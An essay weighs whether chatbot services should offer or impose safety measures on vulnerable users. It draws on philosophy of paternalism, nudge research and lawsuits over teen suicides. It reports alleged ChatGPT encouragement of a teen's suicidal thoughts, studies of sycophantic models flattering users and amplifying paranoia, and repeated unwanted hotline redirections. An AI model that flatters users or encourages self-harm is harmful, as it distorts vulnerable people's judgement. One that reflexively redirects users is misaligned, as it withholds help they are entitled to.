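# Offering or imposing safety interventions in chatbot conversations with vulnerable users

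## What it means to offer or impose a safety intervention

A safety intervention in a chatbot conversation is anything the service does to protect the user beyond answering the message. It can be as minor as showing a crisis hotline number or as drastic as calling the police. The service offers an intervention if the user can easily decline it and keep talking, and imposes one if it takes effect whether or not the user agrees. People disagree about when a service may impose an intervention rather than offer it, most of all when the user is in a mental health crisis or is a child.

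Two invented users will serve as test cases throughout.

Dana is 34. It is the middle of the night, and she has been talking for three hours to a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. She has written twice that she does not want to wake up. The service showed her a hotline number, but she dismissed it and kept talking.

Leo is 15. He chats for four hours a day and sleeps badly. Nothing he has written suggests a crisis.

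### The ladder of interventions

The entries below cover the measures a chatbot service can take, roughly from lightest to heaviest. Each entry describes a typical version, and real products vary.

| Measure | What happens | Cost of refusing | Who can lift it | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A hotline number or a note about local help appears | None | The user | Nobody |
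| Reminder | A message suggests a break | One tap | The user | Nobody |
| Changeable default | A protective setting, such as a one-hour daily limit, stays on until the user turns it off | A visit to the settings | The user | Nobody |
| Added friction | The user must wait half a minute, or answer a question, before the next reply | Time and annoyance | The user, by putting up with it | Nobody |
| Locked default | A protective setting, such as no chats after 10 p.m., stays on and the user cannot change it | Refusal is impossible | Usually a parent | The parent |
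| Forced pause | The chatbot will not reply for a period | Refusal is impossible | Nobody, until the time runs out | Nobody |
| Session limit | The service stops after a cap on continuous or daily use | Refusal is impossible | Nobody, until the next session or day | Nobody |
| Human review | An employee or contractor reads the conversation | Refusal is impossible, and the user may not know | The company | The reviewer |
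| Notice to a third party | A parent, chosen contact, counsellor or emergency service receives a message | Refusal is impossible once the message has gone out | Nobody | The recipient |
| Loss of the account | The service shuts the user out | Refusal is impossible | The company, perhaps on appeal | Usually nobody |

Human review and notice to a third party are both forms of escalation, which means passing a case from the chatbot to a person.

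Services already use interventions at both ends of this range. OpenAI's announcement *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes wider access to crisis hotlines and "gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions". In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let a user name someone to be notified when the user may need support. Parents who use the company's parental controls already receive safety notifications about their teenagers.

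One measure in the 2025 announcement does not have its own level among these interventions. When a conversation turns sensitive, OpenAI may move it to a safer model without the user's agreement, and the user can keep talking. This intervention is imposed, but it probably bothers most people less than a recurring reminder does.

Cases like that are why it helps to treat "offered" and "imposed" as matters of degree, along three dimensions.

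Interventions differ most obviously in how hard they are to refuse. The mildest take almost no effort to refuse and are mostly nudges, which change how choices are presented to steer people without removing any option or making it much harder to choose. The standard definition comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* quotes it, a nudge alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive". Sunstein counts reminders, warnings and default rules as nudges. The label is harder to apply to measures that add friction. A ten-second wait before the next reply is a nudge on any reading, but ten minutes of questions before every reply would drive most people away, even though the service hasn't formally forbidden anything.

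Safety measures also differ in who can lift them. Suppose Leo's account has a two-hour daily cap. If Leo can raise it himself in the settings, it is an offer that takes a little effort to decline. If only his mother can raise it, it is a locked default, though he can try to persuade her. If the company fixes it for every user under 18, he has no one to persuade. Users can also set limits that they cannot immediately undo. Dana might decide one calm afternoon that the chatbot should stop replying to her at midnight and that she should not be able to reverse this until morning. This is precommitment, a limit people place on their own later choices. At two in the morning it restricts her as any forced pause would, but she chose it herself.

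People can easily overlook who else learns of the measure, because that can change without affecting the conversation. During human review, Dana and the chatbot can keep talking while a stranger reads what she wrote about not wanting to wake up. Many people would mind that more than a twenty-minute pause. Unlike a pause, a notice to a friend or parent also can't be undone once they have read it.

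The order of the rungs is therefore only approximate. A five-minute forced pause is lighter than a locked default that keeps a teenager out every evening for a year. Losing an account may be a serious loss for someone who talks to nobody else, but it is only a nuisance for someone who uses the chatbot to plan meals. The clearest break is between added friction and the locked default, where the user can no longer refuse.

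### Who is vulnerable, and to what

A vulnerable user is one who is more likely than most to come to harm through a conversation, because of age, illness, crisis or dependence. Vulnerability may last for years or for an hour. Leo is vulnerable because he is 15, so he will still be vulnerable tomorrow. Dana is an adult who is vulnerable because of the state she is in tonight, which a service would miss if it looked only at her profile.

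OpenAI uses similar categories. It tracks signs of psychosis or mania, signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and what it calls emotional reliance, an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Psychosis, a condition in which a person may lose touch with reality, poses a particular difficulty for anyone offering help because the user may not believe they need any.

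Dana and Leo also face different kinds of danger. Dana's is acute. If something terrible happens, it may happen within hours, and nobody will be able to reverse it. Waiting a week to see whether a gentle measure works may be too long, but to act at once, the service must rely on just two sentences of evidence.

Leo's problem shows only as a pattern over weeks, since none of his messages would alarm anyone on its own and one evening of chatting does little damage. Even the pattern is ambiguous, because the chatbot may be keeping him awake, or he may be chatting because he cannot sleep. But his parents or the service have time to try a reminder, see whether it changes anything, and try something firmer if it does not. If the harm is lost sleep and neglected homework, he can recover from most of it, and a hotline number would not address either problem.

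So a measure that suits one of them may fail the other. A session limit that ends every conversation after two hours might help Leo, but it would have cut Dana off an hour ago, perhaps in the middle of the only conversation she was having that night. Sending emergency services to Leo's house because he chats too much would be absurd, but for Dana it is at least a serious question. Both have been online for hours, so a rule based only on time would treat them the same way.

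### Paternalism, soft and hard

The philosophical name for what an imposing service does is usually paternalism, and the word needs some care.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and is done only because of a belief that it will benefit that person.

Soft paternalism permits interfering with a person's choice only when the choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. If the person is choosing freely and knows the facts, the interference has to stop.

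Hard paternalism at least sometimes permits interference even with informed and voluntary choices. A hard paternalist may keep restraining someone who understands the danger and accepts it.

The usual illustration comes from John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander can't warn him because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold the man back to learn whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist must let him go, but a hard paternalist may still stop him. In Dana's case, both would probably agree that someone should spend the first ten minutes finding out what she meant and what state she is in. They would disagree only if she turned out to be lucid and her wish settled, which a chatbot talking to her at two in the morning would struggle to establish.

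Definitions of soft paternalism differ slightly in when they allow interference. The encyclopedia's short definition allows it only to determine whether the person is acting voluntarily and knowingly. In Arneson's (1998) *Paternalism*, an entry in another reference work, the test is whether the person chose the action "in a substantially voluntary way". If a clinician has already concluded that Dana's wish comes from an episode of illness and is not voluntary in that sense, the encyclopedia's definition leaves nothing more to determine, so it is unclear what would justify holding her back any longer. Arneson's wording allows the interference to continue while the impairment lasts. The definition above covers both.

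According to the encyclopedia, Mill held that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify doing so, whereas with a child, anyone who objects to the interference has to justify the objection. Leo, at 15, is somewhere in between, and much of the disagreement about teenagers is about how mature they are.

The three conditions also mean that some imposed interventions are not paternalism. Dana's midnight cut-off fails the second condition because she consented to it. Closing an account purely to avoid a lawsuit fails the third because the company isn't acting for the user's welfare. In practice, motives are mixed, and the encyclopedia itself raises the question of whether "only" is too strong. Still, the third condition is a reason for some caution when a company describes its own restrictions as care.

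### Why the question became urgent

For a long time, the question of whether to offer or impose a safety intervention was mostly about seat belts, drugs and hospital patients, and two deaths did much to extend it to chatbots.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to artificial characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that they contributed to his death.

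Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the company's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because OpenAI put continued engagement ahead of his safety. They also allege in the complaint that OpenAI already used blocking technology against requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

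OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company answered in court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used it.

The two accounts are close to a dispute about offering and imposing. OpenAI points to a hundred offers of help, and the parents ask why nobody made the conversation stop. The case is not a clean test of the two approaches, though, because the parents also allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If that is right, the replies themselves were a large part of the failure, and offers of help made alongside such encouragement are weak evidence of what offers can do in a well-run service.

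TIME reports that under OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines, its models were to refuse outright when a user raised self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI amended the guidelines to say that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", while forbidding it to encourage self-harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raines, calls this an intentional decision to put engagement first. The wording is also consistent with a more charitable reading, that a chatbot should not cut off a person in despair. Raine's parents have since campaigned for guardrails, as CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* describes. Adam's Law is discussed later with the other legislation.

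More suits followed. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits, including the Raines', into a single proceeding, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the number may have reached 33, according to a local outlet, Focal News, in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family lost their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, in April 2026. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, two of the heavier measures on the ladder. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. Whether the law can hold the company responsible was still unresolved that December, according to KQED's report from the San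 Francisco courtroom, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in the same week as five private plaintiffs. The eight state suits share the same counsel and long identical passages, so they are better read as one coordinated action than as eight separate findings.

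Lawsuits show how badly things may have gone for particular families, but not how many users are in Dana's position. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding shares of messages are 0.05% (which counts implicit as well as explicit signs of suicidal thinking), 0.01% and 0.03%.

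These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society estimated that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation for emotional attachment gives 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

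These figures are OpenAI's estimates about its own users, and the company warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. They count signs in text, not people who are ill or in danger. OpenAI also says it has to tolerate some false positives, or flagged users who are in no danger, to catch a useful share of the real cases. Leo might not be counted, since long hours alone do not meet OpenAI's description of emotional reliance.

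The right response is not obvious even when the system has flagged a user correctly. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health situations. The raters agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time.

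## The case for offering help and leaving the choice to the user

One view is that a service should almost never impose an intervention on an adult user. It should make help easy to see and accept, then let the user decide. This view draws on John Stuart Mill's question of who has the right to run a person's life, and on behavioural economists' later work on how to help people who often choose badly without taking the choice away from them.

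### Mill and the harm principle

Mill's harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion. He had in mind the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, so the principle isn't limited to governments.

Mill's reasons are partly about knowledge. A person has much more at stake in their own life than any outsider does, and Mill thought that even "the most ordinary man or woman" knows their own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders have to rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong, and even when these are right, outsiders are likely to misapply them to the particular case.

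Mill's description, written with lawmakers and neighbours in mind, also fits a program that flags conversations because they resemble other people's. The service has only Dana's two sentences and the time of night. Dana knows whether she meant them, whether she has written the same thing every night for a year, and whether her sister is asleep in the next room.

Mill thought people owed each other more help than they usually gave. He allowed that advice might be "offered to him, even obtruded on him", meaning pushed on someone who did not ask for it, as long as the person remained the final judge. By that standard, a service may show Dana the hotline number again or ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, but it may not lock her out if she is a competent adult. Mill also expected coercion to backfire, because people with any independence of character would rebel against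 it. A chatbot user could do so by opening a different chatbot when the first one stops replying.

The principle covers only people "of full age" who have "the ordinary amount of understanding". Leo is a minor, and Dana may not have that understanding tonight.

Mill considered an obvious objection: if we protect children from themselves, why not adults who are just as incapable of governing themselves? He answered that society has had a person's whole childhood to make them capable of rational conduct, and has itself to blame if it failed. That is a fair reply about drunkenness and idleness, two of his examples. It does not work for a woman whose judgement was sound last week and may be sound again next week, since schooling does not prevent an episode of depression. His example of the damaged bridge makes it easier to justify stopping her, at least briefly.

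### Libertarian paternalism

The economic argument starts with Thaler and Sunstein (2003), who in *Libertarian Paternalism* reject the assumption that people always choose in their own best interest. In one study they cite, employees looked at forecasts of retirement income from three unlabelled investment portfolios: their own, and two that matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

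Somebody has to decide how to present the options. Thaler and Sunstein imagine the director of a cafeteria who notices that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She could arrange them to make her customers better off, arrange them at random, or try to make everyone as obese as possible, and hardly anyone would defend the last two choices.

Pension plans have the same problem, because an employer needs some rule for staff who never return the enrolment form. In one study, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86% when employers enrolled people automatically and let them opt out. Making everyone choose doesn't avoid the problem, since many people would rather not choose.

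Thaler and Sunstein conclude that if some steering is unavoidable, planners should steer people towards what is good for them and leave them free to choose otherwise. They call this libertarian paternalism. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* defines the standard as making people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein also required that a nudge be avoidable with little effort or expense.

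Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, point out that confused or badly motivated plans do less damage when people can reject them. This matters with chatbots because a company may want longer conversations to increase revenue, or shorter ones because it fears a lawsuit.

A chatbot service is in much the same position as the cafeteria. Three hours into Dana's conversation, it can end each reply with a question that invites another message, or it can suggest a break. It can put the hotline number above the text box or behind three menus. Whatever it does will have some effect on her, so a policy of just letting people talk is not neutral.

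Thaler and Sunstein would prefer to choose between such designs by measuring costs and benefits. Where that is impossible, they suggest using the option most people would pick if they had to choose, asking people to choose, or using the default that the fewest people opt out of. The last test is weak for chatbots because a user who leaves a nightly reminder on may never have opened the settings, and Thaler and Sunstein think inertia may be the main reason people keep defaults. A company would learn more by asking new users whether they want a reminder.

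Sunstein and Thaler, unlike Mill, do not rule out compulsion in principle. They think it would be "fanatical" to let freedom of choice always override other considerations, and Sunstein accepts compulsory seat belts. They favour offers unless there is strong enough evidence for compulsion.

### Weighing the people who don't need help

Camerer, Issacharoff, Loewenstein and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a related test called asymmetric paternalism. A measure passes if it greatly helps people who are making a mistake and does little or no harm to everyone else.

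The idea fits in one line. Let *p* be the share of people who are making a mistake, *B* the benefit of the measure to each of them, and *C* its cost to each of the others. Leaving aside the expense of running the measure and its effect on company profits, it is worth having if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose a service flags 1,000 users, of whom 100 are in danger. Intervening does more good than harm only if the benefit to each person in danger is more than nine times the harm to each person who isn't. Dismissing a hotline card takes two seconds, or half an hour in total for the other 900 users, so the card is worth showing even if only one person uses it. If the service sends the police instead, officers will visit 900 people who were in no danger.

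This is a strong argument for offers when a service cannot tell users apart very well. But the test does not favour offers as such, since police visits could also pass it if they saved enough lives. Camerer and colleagues also gave cooling-off periods as an example, and a forced five-minute pause is similar to a short cooling-off period.

Even an offer that is easy to ignore can annoy people. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who kept trying to correct the chatbot's mistakes and repeatedly received links to a crisis hotline. That can feel insulting to someone who is arguing about facts. Still, the user could ignore the links and keep arguing, which a forced pause with each link would have prevented.

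The other practical argument is that imposing interventions may make users disclose less. Dana may have written those two sentences partly because she thought nothing would happen. If she learns that such sentences lead to a police visit or a locked account, she may keep quiet next time, or move to a service with fewer safeguards. The Nation makes a similar argument about survivors of sexual assault, who may avoid chatbots altogether if others can use their conversations against them. How many people would react this way is an empirical question, and crisis lines have more experience with it than chatbot companies do.

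### Who argues this way about chatbots

Civil liberties groups have made parts of this case against two bills in the US Congress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes one of them, the CHATBOT Act. According to EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), the bill would require companies to offer parents an account with a full record of their teenager's conversations, and to alert them if the teenager tried to get round the controls. EFF objects that families differ, that 13-year-olds differ from 17-year-olds, and that such a record would attract hackers and litigants. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* adds that the law would lock in one product design.

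The other bill, the GUARD Act, would require identity-linked age checks for AI companions. Techdirt's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), which presents EFF's argument, warns that many people may go without these services to protect their privacy.

These are mainly objections to government mandates and surveillance. Most of them would not apply to a company that chose on its own to pause Dana's conversation, without telling anyone.

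The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, objects more directly to imposed limits. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) lists regulating time limits among the things lawmakers should not do. Ambrose would prefer that companies give parents good tools, including time limits, and credits the CHATBOT Act, despite its flaws, with recognising the role of parents. However, a time limit set by Leo's mother would still be a locked default for him.

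For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one for people who feel addicted to chatbots and one about the dangers of AI. They conclude that safety measures should respect people's autonomy, and cite earlier research in which abrupt refusals by chatbots caused distress.

Noshin and Sultana's own counts support this view less well. They put 72 posts in a category for coping strategies and self-help, but 153 in one for relapse, recovery and support. Many of the people in the second category had apparently already decided to cut down and were struggling to do it. Users also don't reject rules altogether. Their suggestions on Reddit include institutional safeguards as well as better prompts and changed habits.

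Developers use some of the same language in their own principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". It sorts instructions by who can override them. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible "guidelines", which users can override just by making clear that they want something different. No user can change the root rules at the other end of the scale. OpenAI alone controls the system level in between and can vary it by age, so it could treat Leo differently from Dana.

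Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says the company's model, Claude, should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It also says reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Sunstein's standard.

They are also wary of a rule that would make Claude always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this is not in the person's interest. They fear that training on such a rule could teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the person. Still, they think Claude should probably follow safe messaging guidelines on suicide by default where the business deploying it might want a conservative approach.

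Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models do not always behave that way. Respect for autonomy is also convenient for a business that would rather not interrupt its customers, so a company's endorsement is weak evidence for the principle, though the principle may still be right.

### Do nudges manipulate people?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that some nudges are less respectful than they look. Giving someone a reason leaves them in control of their own thinking, but a nudge that exploits laziness or a quirk of attention bypasses that thinking, so their choice partly reflects the designer's tactics. With an open ban, people at least know that someone is restricting them and can object.

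This complaint applies to some measures on the ladder more than others. It applies less to a hotline number, which gives Dana information, than to a default that works only because Leo never opens the settings. A companion chatbot could do worse than either by telling a lonely user that it will be hurt if they don't go to bed.

One reply is to require openness. *Reaching the last mile* (2026), a paper on patient-support chatbots in the EU, distinguishes nudges from manipulation. A chatbot can nudge patients by reminding them that their exercises are due and asking whether they want to start now or later, but telling them that skipping exercises means failing their family is manipulation. By the paper's standard, a nudge must be optional, explained and truthful, and must not exploit fear or guilt. A service could meet those conditions by telling Leo, "You asked for a reminder at ten, and it's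 ten now."

Openness answers most of the objection, but a default can exploit inertia even when the company explains it clearly. Some critics of nudging therefore prefer "boosts," which improve people's general ability to decide for themselves. Sunstein's example is teaching financial literacy instead of enrolling people in a pension automatically. For Leo, a boost might be a lesson on how companion chatbots hold attention and how to plan an evening around sleep. However, boosts take time, and Dana needs help tonight.

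Learning about a risk may also leave behaviour unchanged. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that labels problems in chatbot replies, such as flattery or unjustified confidence, and explains them when the user clicks. Forty-five frequent users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all reported greater awareness of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change how they behaved. The study was small and was not about people in crisis, so we can't tell from it how large the gap between awareness and behaviour would be for Dana or Leo.

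### Do nudges do enough?

A nudge can be respectful and still achieve very little. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 publications covering over two million people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a random person who received the nudge would do better than a random person who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

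But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates averages like this one. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias in their own data. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed that data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using statistical models of how results go unpublished. The average fell to *d* = 0.04, or about 51% on the same scale, with an uncertainty range extending down to zero. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one barely does.

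For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run, published or not. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

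I'd trust the 1.4 more than either pooled average, because nobody selected those trials for their results.

 They were not about people in crisis, though, and mostly concerned everyday matters such as paying a bill or signing up for a programme.

As an illustration, if a well-designed offer had the same effect on the 1.2 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT each week, about 16,800 more of them would accept help, with almost no burden on anyone else. That is a good reason to make the offer. But more than 98% of them would still do what they would have done anyway, which is a serious weakness when people could die.

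### What this view recommends for Dana and Leo

Defenders of this view would want the chatbot to make Dana a much better offer than the one she dismissed. It should ask her plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself. It should offer her a text line as well as a phone number, or help her write to a friend, and keep talking to her if she refuses. It should not lock her out or call the police. On a calmer day, the service could offer her the midnight cut-off.

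But all this assumes that Dana is fit to judge. Sunstein's standard, "as judged by themselves", does not specify whether to use Dana's judgement tonight or her judgement next week. If her state has distorted her judgement, Mill's claim that she knows best is also much weaker. Anyone who would still only offer help has to accept that some people will refuse it and die, including some whom a firmer measure might have saved.

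Leo is a child, so Mill's principle does not protect him from interference, but gentle measures suit his case better than imposed ones. The service could set a ten o'clock reminder that he can turn off. It could also offer his mother controls, so that she can set a limit if he is still awake at two in the morning after a month of reminders. A fixed cap for every user under 18 would be the last resort, because it would also restrict teenagers who sleep well.

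## The case for imposing protection

An offer of protection doesn't help a person who turns it down. People who favour imposing protection think that this is often the person who needs it most, and that respect for her choice is a poor reason to let her come to serious harm. The philosopher Sarah Conly gives this view a full defence in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She wrote about food, tobacco and debt, and argued for laws rather than company policies, but her conditions for coercion apply fairly well to chatbots.

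### Conly's coercive paternalism

Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he doesn't believe her warning, she would grab his arm. Hardly anyone would object to that, and Mill's example of a person about to cross a damaged bridge is much the same.

Conly goes further than Mill because she thinks ordinary life is full of similar mistakes, and that information often fails to correct them. A motorcyclist without a helmet may know the accident figures and still be unable to picture life after a head injury. Smokers typically wish they had never started, yet about 20% of American adults smoked when she wrote, despite public warnings and high prices. She also objects to nudges, because they manipulate people instead of respecting their reasoning, and because they leave the bad option open, so many people still take it. In *Against Autonomy*, she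 calls this "the worst of both worlds". Later trials found that nudges have a small effect on average, which supports her claim that many people still take the bad option.

Her coercion is supposed to serve goals that people already have. Conly can't understand why anyone collects licence plates, but she would leave the collectors alone. She also gives up on the line between soft and hard paternalism, because knowledge and voluntariness come in degrees and she sees no natural point at which a choice becomes voluntary enough to be off limits. What matters is whether interfering gains more than it costs. She sets four conditions:

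1. The activity really does work against the person's own long-term goals.
2. The measure works. It has to reduce the activity, and the reduction has to bring the benefit that justified it.
3. The benefits are greater than the costs, including the psychological ones.
4. No other way of preventing the activity has a better balance of benefits over costs.

Conly's easiest case is New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants. A year-long campaign to persuade restaurants to give them up had changed nothing. After the ban, the share of restaurants using them fell from 50% to less than 2%, and diners lost nothing they cared about, since nobody has a particular taste for trans fats. She is much more doubtful about the city's proposal to stop people buying soda with food stamps. People enjoy soda, they could pay cash for it or switch to juice with as many calories, and the rule would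 have singled out the poor.

### Testing a session limit

Suppose a law required every companion chatbot to stop after two hours' use a day.

For Leo, four hours of chatting probably works against things he wants, such as being awake at school. But some adults write long stories with chatbot characters and value that time for its own sake. A reviewer for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, makes this objection about cigarettes, arguing that someone might choose smoking as part of a life devoted to pleasure, as an end in itself rather than a bad means to some other end. Conly can reply that nearly everyone wants to be healthy, but a cap on all users still overrides the people who have thought about it and prefer the chatbot.

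The limit also helps only if Leo chats less and then sleeps more. Conly warns that a ban on cupcakes could leave everyone eating layer cake. Similarly, Leo could open another chatbot or watch videos until two. Even an account ban may not keep someone out. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and learned after the shooting that she had opened another, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a bill on crisis pauses.

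The burdens of imposed protection fall mainly on people who have few others to talk to. But Conly points out that gentle measures are burdensome too, and that some people would rather have a firm rule than be "constantly hectored". For example, a teenager who has dismissed the same reminder every night for a year might prefer a firm rule.

I therefore think a two-hour cap for everyone fails at least the third condition, and it has not been shown to meet the second. A night-time limit for users under 18 does better, because most teenagers have several long-term goals that depend on sleep and few have any that depend on talking to a companion chatbot in the middle of the night.

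### What the cost-benefit test leaves out

A mostly critical review of Conly's *Against Autonomy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to weighing freedom as one good among others. The reviewer reads Mill as holding that choosing how to live is part of what makes a human life go well. We let badly informed people vote, and we let competent patients refuse treatment even when refusing harms their health. The reviewer doubts that a consequence-based theory can explain such a right.

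This is a serious objection to a daily cap on adults, which restricts how they spend their evenings for as long as it lasts. It is weaker against a twenty-minute interruption, after which the user can make her own choices again. And the patient's right to refuse depends on competence, which is in doubt in Dana's case.

The Future of Freedom Foundation's reviewer asks why, if people choose badly for themselves, we should expect officials to choose well for others, especially when officials have their own interests. Conly answers that all law is open to misuse and that we accept the risk because law does more good than harm. She relies on democracy, transparency and fair elections to limit that risk.

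That answer is weaker when a company imposes the protection. Dana can't vote out the people who write a chatbot's crisis policy, and she may never see the policy. Conly's argument supports rules made in public more strongly than rules a company makes on its own.

### How a conversation can weaken judgement

Conly's argument starts from mistakes that people make even without a chatbot. A chatbot may add to those mistakes, and so change the judgement the user relies on to decide whether to accept help.

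*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so the models learn to agree too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a user suspects that his colleagues are excluding him, and the chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable, in fluent and confident prose. He becomes surer and says so. Because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next reply starts from the stronger belief. If he also sees less of his friends, he loses the people who might have told him he was wrong.

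Two of the researchers treat patients in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis and mania. To test part of the account, the researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering why their team had not invited them to lunch. A third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. After allowing for each speaker's own earlier level, more paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot.

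No human took part in the simulation, however, and the researchers told the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop can occur, but not how often it does. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises the comparison with *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people, as more figurative than accurate, since the chatbot isn't ill. It also points out that nobody has studied the reported cases systematically, so we don't know what most of these people were suffering from.

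There is better evidence that sycophancy affects ordinary users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people on 11,587 prompts and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers concede in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, that any single human baseline is imperfect because people want different things from an adviser and an assistant.

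They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for being in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to make amends. Making the tone neutral did not reduce the effect, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI.

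The live experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, which the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Without a neutral chatbot, we can't tell how much of the gap came from the flattery. The researchers also asked about quarrels right after a single conversation, a situation quite different from a suicidal crisis or months of lost sleep.

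Still, both papers make the standard "as judged by themselves" harder to apply. If three hours with an agreeable companion have made Dana's despair seem more reasonable to her, her dismissal of the hotline card is weaker evidence of what she wants. The research gives the service a reason to check what she wants, but it doesn't justify ignoring her refusal.

### Who designs the offer

A company might not want to fix this, because it may lose customers if it removes the flattery. In the same experiments, after the live chat, people trusted the sycophantic version 8% to 9% more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

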